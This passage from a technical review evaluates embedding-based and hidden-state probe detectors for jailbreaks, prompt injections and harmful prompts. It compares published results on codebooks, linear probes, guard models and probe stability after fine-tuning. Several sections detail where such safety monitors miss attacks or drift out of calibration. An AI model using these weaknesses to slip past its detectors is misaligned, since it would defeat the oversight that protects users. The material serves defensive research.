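| GTE | 1,024 | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

Replacing logistic regression with a random forest raised the score by about 0.12 for every embedder, while switching embedders never changed it by more than 0.04. GTE and MiniLM score almost the same, although GTE's embeddings are almost three times as long. The embedders also differ in size and training data, so the OpenAI model's small lead can't be attributed to its objective.

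The weak results for logistic regression are the most relevant to a developer with few labels. A random forest can learn many separate regions where attacks occur, but it needs examples from each, and here it had more than 370,000 training prompts. Logistic regression is a linear probe, so it separates the classes along a single direction. It did only moderately better than guessing with the same training set, so these embeddings don't seem to have a single "injection" direction that could be found with a few hundred labels.

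A single Hugging Face dataset supplied about 97% of the prompts before Ayub and Majumdar removed duplicates, so this test result mostly reflects performance on that source and may not extend to others.

The F1 scores in their comparison with existing detectors are also misleading. Three fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 detectors had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.86, just below the best embedding-based detector's 0.87, but their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.53, which is close to chance. Their precision was about 0.76 and their recall at least 0.91. A detector that flagged nearly every prompt as malicious would have a precision of only about 0.24, the share of malicious prompts in the data. The figures make sense if the F1 scores treat harmless prompts as the positive class, because labelling every prompt harmless would then give an F1 of 0.87. The embedding-based detector does have a higher AUC than the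 others, but it had the advantage of being trained on the other four fifths of the same collection.

### Following the sequence of token vectors

An average over all tokens discards their order. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, use the order instead. They treat the token vectors of a text as a path and fit a matrix that predicts each vector from the one before it, after extending the vectors with additional computed features. They fit one matrix to safe texts and another to unsafe ones. For a new text, they add up the squared prediction errors of each matrix, take the square roots, E_safe and E_unsafe, and compute

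score = E_unsafe − E_safe

A low score means the matrix fitted to unsafe texts predicted the path better, so the detector flags texts that score below a threshold. Akrout and colleagues fit separate matrices for prompts and responses and combine their errors, because whether an answer is safe can depend on the question.

The table shows F1 in percent for three embedding models on responses of all lengths from two datasets, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails. BeaverTails is a collection of questions and chatbot answers with safety labels.

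| Embedder | Parameters | Aegis, response only | Aegis, with prompt | BeaverTails, response only | BeaverTails, with prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Embed | 0.6B | 72.9 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Mistral | 7.2B | 67.5 | 67.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3 | 8.0B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 78.7 |

The smallest model did best on BeaverTails and nearly matched the largest on Aegis. Akrout and colleagues attribute Llama-3's lead on Aegis to its decoder design, which they argue captures how a response depends on its prompt. But they list Qwen3-Embed as a decoder too, so decoder design can't explain the difference. The models also vary in size and training, and the gaps are at most a few points.

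With prompts included, Qwen3-Embed's F1 on BeaverTails rises from 80.0 for all responses to 86.7 for those of at least 150 tokens. Most of that gain probably comes from the larger share of unsafe responses among the long ones, which the reported scores imply is about two thirds, compared with about 55% overall. That difference alone would raise the F1 of a detector that flagged everything from 71 to about 80. Accuracy rises by only three points, from 78.4% to 81.4%.

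Akrout and colleagues say the method needs no task-specific training, but fitting the matrices requires texts labeled safe or unsafe. They don't report a probe on averaged vectors from the same models, so it is unclear whether token order adds anything to the information a much simpler detector could use.

### Nearest neighbours and codebooks of known attacks

Retrieval embeddings also allow detection without training a classifier at all. The developer stores the embeddings of known attacks, often called a codebook, and compares each new message with all of them. If f(x) is the embedding of message x, scaled to length 1, and c is a stored embedding of the same length, the score is the highest cosine similarity:

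s(x) = max over c of f(x) · c

The detector flags the message if s(x) reaches a threshold. Detecting a new kind of attack requires only a new entry, and a reviewer can see which known attack caused a flag.

Unlike a probe, the rule cannot learn to give little weight to the parts of the embedding that reflect the topic. Cosine similarity has no learned weights, so the score mostly reflects whatever dominates the embedding. For example, if a codebook contains only "If you loved me, you would stay", then under the made-up similarities from the paraphrase example, the polite request to stay scores 0.6 and the complaint about money scores 0.2. Any threshold low enough to catch the complaint also flags the polite request.

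In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 13,811 English attack prompts. An English codebook might also catch attacks in Russian, Chinese and Arabic, because a multilingual embedder should place a translation near its original. To check this, they translated the test prompts with two systems and compared three embedders. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of at most 1%. The last column is the range over the three languages and both translation systems.

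| Test data | BGE-M3, English | E5-large, English | Jina v3, English | BGE-M3, translated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same source as the codebook | 25.6% | 24.4% | 12.4% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Prompt injections from another source | 91.9% | 95.2% | 93.8% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation hurt performance much less than a change of dataset did. The second set consists largely of standard attack templates, which suit a codebook well. Aegis 2.0 covers many kinds of harmful content that follow no template, and the method missed about 19 in 20 of its unsafe prompts with every embedder. On the same English prompts, the AUC for BGE-M3 was only about 0.62, so a different threshold would not have solved the problem.

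The low recall on data from the codebook's own source is more surprising, since those attacks should have close neighbours. The harmless prompts from that source evidently have close neighbours too, which forces the threshold up.

Adding entries does not solve this. At a fixed threshold, a new entry can only raise the maximum similarity, so it can add flags but never remove one. When Alanova and colleagues tested codebooks of different sizes on the same source, going from a quarter of the entries to all of them raised English recall from 94.8% to 98.1%, but also raised the false positive rate from 63.2% to 80.1%. For prompts translated into Russian with Google Translate, recall rose from 77.1% to 90.8% and the false positive rate from 32.8% to 55.5%. A single harmless prompt stored by mistake can also cause false alarms for prompts that resemble it. Alanova and colleagues kept a prompt if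 either of two safety models confirmed that it was unsafe, a lenient rule that may have let some harmless prompts through.

In another experiment, they placed the filter in front of three chatbots and counted successful attacks. The filter reduced these by an average of 96.2% on data from the codebook's source and 18.6% on Aegis 2.0. The 96.2% figure can't describe a filter with 1% false positives. Judging by their numbers, only eight of 500 attacks got past the filter in one Russian test, but about 390 would have if its recall were 22%. The filter must have used a much looser threshold, which would also have blocked many harmless prompts.

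Storing harmless examples as well should reduce the problem. Galinkin and Sablotny did this in their nearest-neighbour detectors, which averaged the labels of the closest stored prompts. With NV-Embed and a single neighbour, the detector had an F1 of 0.793, not far below that of their trained classifiers. It missed 12% of jailbreaks, fewer than any random forest, but its false positive rate of 3.1% was more than three times theirs.

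### Matching texts to labels, and fine-tuning

A developer can also treat the label as the passage to retrieve. In *ATEB*, Han, Palma Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested two embedders this way on tasks beyond ordinary search, including safety. They compared Google's Gecko with a version of the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma that they had trained on 76 general embedding datasets. On BeaverTails, where guessing gives 50%, Gemma classified 55.9% of question-and-answer pairs correctly and Gecko 54.7%. On a second safety task, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, both scored exactly 50%.

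These scores are weak evidence of what a probe could achieve. Han and colleagues appear to have compared the embedding of each text with the embeddings of the labels, so an unsafe text was detected only if it was closer to a description of "unsafe" than to one of "safe". Embeddings could separate the two classes perfectly along some direction and still fail this test. The topic of a harmful answer about drugs is drugs, and retrieval training doesn't teach a model to place such an answer near a text about safety categories.

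Han and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma to match texts with labels. Ordinary in-batch negatives don't work for this, because two unsafe texts in one batch have the same correct label, and the loss would treat each one's label as a mismatch for the other. To avoid this, the researchers gave each example a unique ID and attached that ID to both the correct and the incorrect label. The encoder can use the ID to find the labels that belong to an example, but not to identify the correct one. They also added a written explanation to each label.

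| Starting point | BeaverTails | HH-RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma, fine-tuned directly | 68.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, general embedding training first | 56.5% | 50.1% |

This comparison comes closer than any other in these studies to isolating the effect of retrieval-style training, because both rows use the same architecture and safety labels. General embedding training made the backbone worse at learning the safety task. It also made the backbone worse at entailment, where accuracy on one dataset was 42.0% without the training and 37.6% with it. Han and colleagues conclude that such training can harm performance on tasks of this kind.

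The absolute scores are a reason for caution. Guessing gives 33% on the entailment task, and much smaller encoders with an ordinary classification head score above 80% on similar data. Matching texts to labels was a poor way to train this model, and the ranking might change with a better method. The 76 datasets were a general collection for sentence embeddings, so the experiment does not separate the effect of retrieval data from that of paraphrase or entailment data.

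A retrieval encoder can become a competitive detector when given an ordinary classification head and enough labels. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty programme for attacks on AI systems, built its SusFactor classifier on a 560-million-parameter multilingual E5 encoder. It first fine-tuned the encoder to recognize similar jailbreaks, then trained it on 68,935 labelled prompts. On 338 successful attacks and 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, SusFactor's AUC was 0.954 and PromptGuard 2's was 0.946, a difference too small to show which is better. On WildGuardTest, a broader set of harmful and harmless prompts, SusFactor scored 0.878 and PromptGuard 2 scored 0.657.

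0DIN also trained the same model without the 3,426 attacks that researchers had submitted to its bounty programme, about 5% of the training data. AUC fell to 0.733 on JailbreakBench and to 0.800 on WildGuardTest. The 0.22 drop on JailbreakBench is more than five times the largest gap between embedders in Ayub and Majumdar's comparison. However, the two experiments use different data, and 0DIN has an interest in the result because it sells access to the submitted attacks. The share of missed attacks rose from 12.1% to 77.5%, partly because the threshold stayed at 0.5. The model also flagged fewer harmless prompts, 1% instead of 9%, and a lower threshold would have caught some of the attacks it missed.

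## Instruction-tuned language models as feature extractors

Instruction tuning trains a language model on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. Developers often follow it with preference training, which rewards the better of two answers. Both stages usually include harmful requests that the model should refuse. Instruction tuning is therefore the only one of the five objectives that regularly rewards a backbone for treating harmful and harmless text differently. Comparisons of chat models with their base models (the same networks before instruction tuning) only partly support the idea that this produces the best vectors for a misuse detector, because probes on the base models do nearly as well.

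### What the two stages reward

In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a request x and learns to predict a good answer, y₁ to y_T:

L_SFT = − Σ (t = 1 to T) log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Instruction tuning uses the CLM loss, but developers usually compute it only on the tokens of the answer. The bigger change is in the data. On ordinary web text, the loss rewards predicting whatever tends to follow "How can I kill a person?", which might be the next line of a crime novel. In instruction tuning, the two requests of pair A call for completely different answers, a refusal for this question and a working command for the one about the Python process.

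Preference training uses two answers to the same request, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model on such comparisons to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the scoring model:

L_DPO = − log σ(β [log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

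Here p₀ is the model before preference training, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β controls how much a departure from p₀ counts. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the log-probability of refusing to explain how to kill a person then rises by 5 and that of explaining it falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.31 with β = 0.1.

Neither loss is computed on an embedding, so any benefit to a probe is again a by-product. Refusing also takes little detailed knowledge of harm. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of one Llama chat model's replies to harmful instructions began with the same few words, while the most common opening for harmless instructions covered about 1% of replies. When they trained the base model to give one fixed refusal to harmful prompts, it learned this within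 about 100 steps, and learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. Refusal training could therefore succeed by attaching a reply to a distinction the model already makes. The experiment can't confirm this, because it tracked the model's replies to harmful prompts, not its hidden states.

### Prompting a judge or training a probe

A developer can use a chat model as a detector by prompting it as a judge, which means showing it a message and asking whether the message is harmful. The other way is to pass the message through the model, take vectors from its layers and train a probe on them. A judge needs no labelled examples, but its verdicts depend on its training and the wording of the prompt. A probe is trained on the developer's own labels and doesn't require the model to generate any text.

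Prompting a model and probing it can give very different results. Wang and colleagues' chat models correctly classified at least 96.5% of malicious prompts when asked directly, even on datasets where their probes missed most of them. A model can identify malicious prompts that a probe on one of its vectors misses.

### Building the probe

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The developer has to choose a layer and use either one token's vector or the average of several tokens' vectors.

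Tsatsos chose the layer without using the test prompts. The prompts form eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe look-alikes. Tsatsos held out one group for testing and used the other seven to choose the layer. For each layer, Tsatsos computed the difference between the average unsafe and average safe vectors on six of the seven groups, used that direction to score the remaining one, and repeated this until all seven had been scored. The probe used the layer with the best average score. For Llama, the choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 depending on the group held out for testing, so a few hundred prompts aren't enough to identify a single best layer.

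Middle layers are a reasonable default source of features. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on every layer of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the middle layers did best, with an average F1 of about 79%. The last layer did worse, probably because it specializes in choosing the next word, much as the last layer of an MLM encoder specializes in predicting masked words.

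The token a probe reads can affect what it detects. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds tokens after the request to signal that the assistant should answer. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, using 864 requests. Both probes were nearly perfect on held-out requests from the same sources. The table shows the share of requests from new sources that each probe flagged across the chat models.

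| Position of the probe | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last token of the request | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Last token of the template | 97–99% | 47–83% |

Cao and colleagues suggest that the template position reflects the model's inclination to refuse, since chat models tend to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. The request position reflects the request's content more closely. The table doesn't show which position ranks requests better, because each probe kept the threshold set on its training sources.

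Vectors at the template's last token also vary less. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found about 9 to 15 effective dimensions there in four chat models, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the text in the three models with reported figures. A chatbot has little reason to refuse when shown a guilt-tripping message, so this position is probably a poor place to look for manipulation.

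With the vectors chosen, the developer rescales each number by its mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ over the training prompts, so that numbers with a naturally large range don't dominate:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Logistic regression then finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimize

½‖w‖² + C Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ (w · zᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. With 4,096 weights and 450 prompts, many weight vectors usually fit the training labels perfectly, and the first term favours a short one. A smaller C strengthens that preference. Tsatsos used C = 1, a common software default, and Cao and colleagues used 0.05.

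### Base models and their chat versions

If safety training created the features that a detector needs, probes on base models should do much worse than probes on chat models. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested three base models and their chat versions in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from one dataset. They gave both versions identical tokens, including the chat template, and trained a new probe on each at four depths. A word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts.

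| Model | Base, AUC | Chat version, AUC | Gain at each depth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 | 0.027–0.043 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 | 0.032–0.038 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 | 0.026–0.030 |

The average AUC is 0.935 for the base models and 0.967 for the chat versions. The base models already achieve about three quarters of the improvement over word counts. The remaining gain is still useful because it halves the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the probe misranks, from 6.5% to 3.3%. Each base model has the same architecture, size and original pretraining as its chat version, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of objectives available for safety data. Its main weakness is that all the prompts come from a single dataset. The chat template may also put base models at a disadvantage because they were not trained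 to follow its format.

In a wider comparison, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters against their chat versions. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and their AUC did not systematically rise after instruction tuning. The model's internal push towards refusal words on harmful prompts was stronger in the chat version in all 18 pairs. However, the probes used the separate updates that parts of each layer add to the hidden state, while a detector would normally use the whole state. The study also measured base models at the end of the raw prompt but chat models at the end of the template. The results of Lee and colleagues are therefore a better guide for someone building a probe.

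Wang and colleagues compared three pairs of models on an out-of-distribution test and concluded that chat models do marginally better, but their results support this for only one pair.

| Model | Base, accuracy | Chat version, accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |
| Average | 41.8% | 39.8% |

The lower accuracy is compatible with the gain in AUC. The test set contains only malicious prompts, so accuracy is recall at a fixed threshold. A chat model could rank prompts better and still have lower recall if its scores shifted downwards. The test doesn't measure how many harmless prompts each probe would flag.

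Other experiments suggest which parts of a model each training stage changes. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a small set of directions that represent moral content in OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. After 1,000 pretraining steps, their cosine similarity with the final pretrained directions was already 0.869. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and preference training and reinforcement learning did not rotate them further. The direction associated with refusal was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its counterpart in the base model. A probe for moral content scored 100% at every checkpoint, so the task was too easy to show whether any stage improved detection.

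Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar contrast between truthfulness and refusal. A probe trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to separate true from false statements also worked on the chat version. Across six datasets, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of the chat model's own probe. For refusal, adding the chat model's own direction to its vectors made it refuse all 100 harmless test prompts, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. The truthfulness probe may be of limited use for detecting manipulation, because it was tested on simple claims, such as which country a city is in, and a manipulator can mislead someone without stating anything false.

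### Reusing a probe after the model changes

If pretraining supplies most of the separation, a probe trained on a base model might keep working after instruction tuning. For each of four base models, Tsatsos tested this on the developer's chat version and on a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on examples produced with its larger reasoning model. Tsatsos left the probe unchanged, including the means and standard deviations used for rescaling.

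The table gives AUC on XSTest, the source of pair A. The best text-only baseline on XSTest reached 0.728. The angle is how far the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotates.

| Base model | AUC on base | Change, distilled | Angle | Change, chat version | Angle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
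| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The probe still performed well in every case, although small losses are possible. For the distilled Llama model, for example, the confidence interval includes losses of up to 0.034, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the test folds share training data. On prompts from OR-Bench, which Tsatsos did not use for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

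A probe's score depends only on movement along its weights *w*, so the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts can rotate by about 30 degrees without changing the gap between their scores. Suppose this difference is (1, 0) in the base model and *w* is also (1, 0). The average scores then differ by 1. If further training changes the difference to (1, 0.6), it has rotated by 31 degrees, but the average scores still differ by 1 because the whole change is perpendicular to *w*.

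The result is different if the line keeps its length as it rotates. The difference becomes (0.86, 0.51), and the scores differ by only 0.86, the cosine of 31 degrees. Even this would do limited damage. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d′ widths apart, then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reducing d′ to 86% of its original value lowers an AUC of 0.93 to about 0.90.

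On the distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted by the cosine, so some of the rotation may have been perpendicular to *w*. The chat versions don't show the same pattern, since the old probe kept less than the cosine predicts in two of the four. The old probes also held up because the successors separate the two groups slightly better, which offsets some of the loss. The rotation doesn't seem specific to safety, since directions based on unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

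Cao and colleagues found the same stability on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data into 138 new versions, many of which refused fewer harmful requests. At the request's last token, the original probe kept 97% to 113% of its separation in every version, even though the vectors had moved. At the chat template's last token, it kept a median of only 38% in the versions whose refusals had weakened. A probe that needs to keep working after model updates should therefore use the request's last token, although the original probe kept only 84% of its separation there on requests from new sources.

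As with the model updates in the first section, the threshold is less stable than the ranking, because shifting every score equally leaves AUC unchanged but can move scores across the threshold. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Lee and colleagues found a more extreme version after fine-tuning that removed refusals. The old probe's AUC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, but its accuracy at the old threshold was at most 60% in 49 of 72 tests (guessing would give 50%).

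Resetting the threshold requires only harmless texts. Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of a sample of harmless prompts scored above it. On new prompts for a Llama model, this raised the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts from 60% to 71%.

### Combining layers

Choosing a single layer discards whatever the others contain. Jiao and colleagues' detector, SIREN, combines them:

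1. Average the token vectors in each layer.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. In each layer, keep the numbers with the largest weights.
4. Multiply them by a layer weight, α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data.
5. Join the results into one long vector and train a small neural network on it.

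If three layers had F1 scores of 79%, 75% and 69%, their weights would be 1, 0.6 and 0. The language model stays frozen. Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models, which are language models that other developers had fine-tuned to write a safety verdict. Each pair in the table shares a backbone, and the scores are F1 averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Backbone | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---:|---:|
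| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN had an advantage because it trained on data from the same seven benchmarks and could learn each one's definition of harm. The Qwen guards still beat it on two of them. SIREN also came out ahead on a benchmark of reasoning traces that it had not trained on, which is stronger evidence in its favor.

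Combining layers improved on the best single-layer probe by about 8 points. Some of that gain may come from using a neural network, because the single-layer probes were linear. Weighting the layers by F1 instead of equally added only about 1.3 points. SIREN used the full training sets of all seven benchmarks, and its classifier for the 4-billion-parameter model has 14 million trainable parameters. It could easily overfit with a few hundred labels, and Jiao and colleagues did not test it with so few.

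### What instruction tuning adds to pretraining and size

Tsatsos also trained new probes on the chat versions. Their average AUC on XSTest was 0.937, about 0.03 higher than the 0.904 for the base models. Lee and colleagues found almost the same gain when they put every prompt in the chat template, which should suit the chat models. Tsatsos used raw text, which should suit the base models, so the prompt format is unlikely to explain the gain.

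On OR-Bench, three of the four chat versions beat their base models by larger margins, 0.03 to 0.11. The chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 0.01 lower than its base model. Instruction tuning may help more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, but one benchmark and four models are weak evidence.

Safety training may not account for the whole gain. New probes on the distilled models also beat those on the base models, by an average of 0.02 on XSTest. DeepSeek made these models by supervised training on reasoning examples, without a reinforcement learning stage. Training on question answering could by itself make harmful requests easier to separate from harmless ones. But the examples may have included refusals, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

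Model size made a less consistent difference. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, moving from the 7-billion to the 13-billion OLMo model raised the average AUC by 0.008 for the base versions and 0.001 for the chat versions. In Tsatsos's experiment, moving from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the base model's AUC by 0.032 but lowered the chat version's by 0.003. Tsatsos ran the 32-billion models at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected their scores. If a developer can already download both versions of a model, switching to the chat version is an improvement that takes less compute than doubling the size.

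The effect of pretraining data is harder to measure. Jiao and colleagues suggest that models learn general features of harm from the safety-related text in their pretraining data, but none of these studies varied that data while keeping the model the same. The base-model results show only that most of the separation comes from pretraining as a whole.

All of these detection tests use requests that someone might make to a chatbot, so they are directly relevant to pair A but much less so to manipulation between people. Refusal training teaches a model to give many different harmful requests the same reply, which might draw their vectors together, as pair C requires. But a chatbot would normally help with a message containing either of the guilt lines, perhaps by suggesting how to respond, so refusal training does little to group them. It doesn't separate the two lines of pair B either, since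 neither calls for a refusal. For these pairs, a chat model's advantage would have to come from practice in advising on such messages, or from the conversations and stories in its pretraining data.

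## Model size, overfitting and instability with few labels

People often worry that larger backbones will overfit small safety datasets, meaning that they fit accidents of the training sample and so do worse on new texts. A larger model can also score below a smaller one for reasons unrelated to overfitting, and each cause has its own remedy.

| Problem | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing the training set | Training accuracy near 100% | None needed unless results on new texts get worse |
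| Failed optimization | Training loss stays at the level of guessing | Smaller updates and longer training |
| Variation between random seeds | The same settings give different scores | Average several runs |
| A threshold that no longer fits | AUC holds up but F1 falls | Reset the threshold |

A random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples and the starting weights of the new classification layer.

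### Why a probe can fit any labels

On a flat surface, a straight line can separate any three points that don't all lie on one line, whatever their labels. But no line can separate the four corners of a square into their two classes if opposite corners share a label. In *d* dimensions, a linear classifier can separate up to *d* + 1 points under any labelling, provided the points are in general position (the equivalent of three points not lying on one line).

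The reason is that there are enough weights to go round. Each training text i with embedding eᵢ gives one equation:

w · eᵢ + b = yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one. With embeddings of 768 numbers there are 769 unknowns, the 768 weights and the offset, but 200 texts give only 200 equations. In general position the equations don't conflict, so a solution exists for every set of labels, including labels from coin flips. Perfect training accuracy on 200 texts therefore proves nothing about whether the embeddings contain information about harm. Even with 1,538 texts, twice the limit, a linear classifier can still fit half of all possible labellings.

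A larger encoder with 1,024 numbers per embedding can also fit any labels for 200 texts, so this kind of memorization can't explain why one size does better than the other. A simple check is to shuffle the labels and train again. Training accuracy may well stay at 100%, but accuracy on new texts should fall to chance.

Regularization, such as the penalty on the length of *w* in the previous section's logistic regression, raises the loss of some solutions more than others. Suppose a harmful and a harmless text have embeddings only 0.1 apart, perhaps because an annotator mislabelled one of them. To give them scores of 1 and −1, *w* needs a length of at least 20, which makes the penalty ½‖w‖² at least 200. Leaving both scores at zero adds only 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4, to the loss, so with C = 1 the total loss is lower if the probe ignores the difference. If the two classes instead differ consistently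 by a distance of 2 along one direction, a *w* of length 1 produces the same scores with a penalty of 0.5.

Longer embeddings don't by themselves make a regularized probe overfit more. The penalty makes the best *w* a weighted sum of the training embeddings, because any component perpendicular to them would make *w* longer without changing any training score. With 200 texts, *w* therefore lies in a space of at most 200 dimensions, whether the embeddings have 768 numbers or 4,096.

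### Fine-tuning runs that never learn

Two studies in 2020 investigated why fine-tuning the 24-layer version of BERT on small datasets sometimes produced classifiers no better than guessing. Researchers had usually blamed the small number of examples or the loss of what the model had learned in pretraining. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) found that the training loss in failed runs stayed near 0.69 (−ln 0.5), the loss of a classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half. The failed models hadn't fitted their training data, so they couldn't have overfitted it. The gradients, which determine how each weight changes, had almost vanished in the lower layers, so only the top layers changed much.

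Mosbach and colleagues tested the role of dataset size by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples each and training with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one run failed across all three. Fewer examples still made the successful models less accurate, but most failures came from stopping training too early.

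Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, identified another cause in the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam includes a correction. BERT's developers had left it out, and many others copied their version. Without the correction, the update at step t is too large by a factor of

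(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

Without Adam's bias correction, updates are too large by a factor of 3.2 at the first step, 6.5 at step 10, 3.2 at step 100 and 1.3 at step 1,000. Three passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 32 take 96 steps, so every update in such a run is more than three times too large. On a small entailment dataset, 48% of the runs without the correction had an accuracy below 55%, and guessing gives about 50%.

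Zhang and colleagues also suspected that BERT's top layers were too specialized in predicting words to be a good starting point. They reset one to six of these layers to random weights and, separately, trained for longer. The table gives the mean test score and standard deviation over 20 seeds with 1,000 training examples, all with the corrected optimizer.

| Task | Three passes | Longer training | Three passes, top layers reset | Longer training, top layers reset |
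|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment | 89.7 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
| Same question | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 77.2 ± 0.7 | 77.6 ± 0.6 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |

Either remedy recovers most of the loss, and combining them adds little. The gain is small on sentiment classification, the task most like flagging a single message. Weight decay, a common regularization method that shrinks the weights towards zero or their pretrained values, brings no noticeable improvement once the optimizer is correct.

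Mosbach and colleagues recommend a corrected optimizer, a small learning rate and 20 passes over the training data instead of three. These changes raised the mean F1 on a paraphrase task from 84.0 to 90.3 and cut the standard deviation from 3.9 to 0.8. Across 450 models trained on the entailment dataset, accuracy on held-out examples did not drop even when models memorized the training set, with training loss as low as 0.00001. The held-out examples came from the same source as the training data, so memorization could still reduce accuracy on data from other sources.

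The 12-layer BERT did not have this instability. With the old recipe, the larger model could do worse than the smaller one because it had failed to learn, and anyone comparing the two could easily have mistaken this for overfitting.

The optimizer in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, includes the correction, but runs can still fail. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) used a corrected optimizer with somewhat higher learning rates, and 9 to 13 of every 20 runs failed.

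Failed optimization may also explain a more recent result on safety data. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two decoders, with 7 billion and 300 million parameters, as prompt classifiers. The larger model had the lower F1 on both ToxicChat (0.207 versus 0.231) and WildGuard (0.735 versus 0.793). They used the same learning rate for both models, although large models often need a lower one, and they report no repeated runs. They kept the best checkpoint from 20 passes over the training data, which should have limited any overfitting late in training. In a later experiment with a similar set-up, the small model reached an F1 of 0.492 on ToxicChat, so the first comparison probably understated what both models could do.

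### Differences between seeds and samples

Even successful runs vary in accuracy. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fine-tuned the same backbone with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 3.3 points in accuracy. If two backbones differ by two or three points after one run each, the gap could be due to chance.

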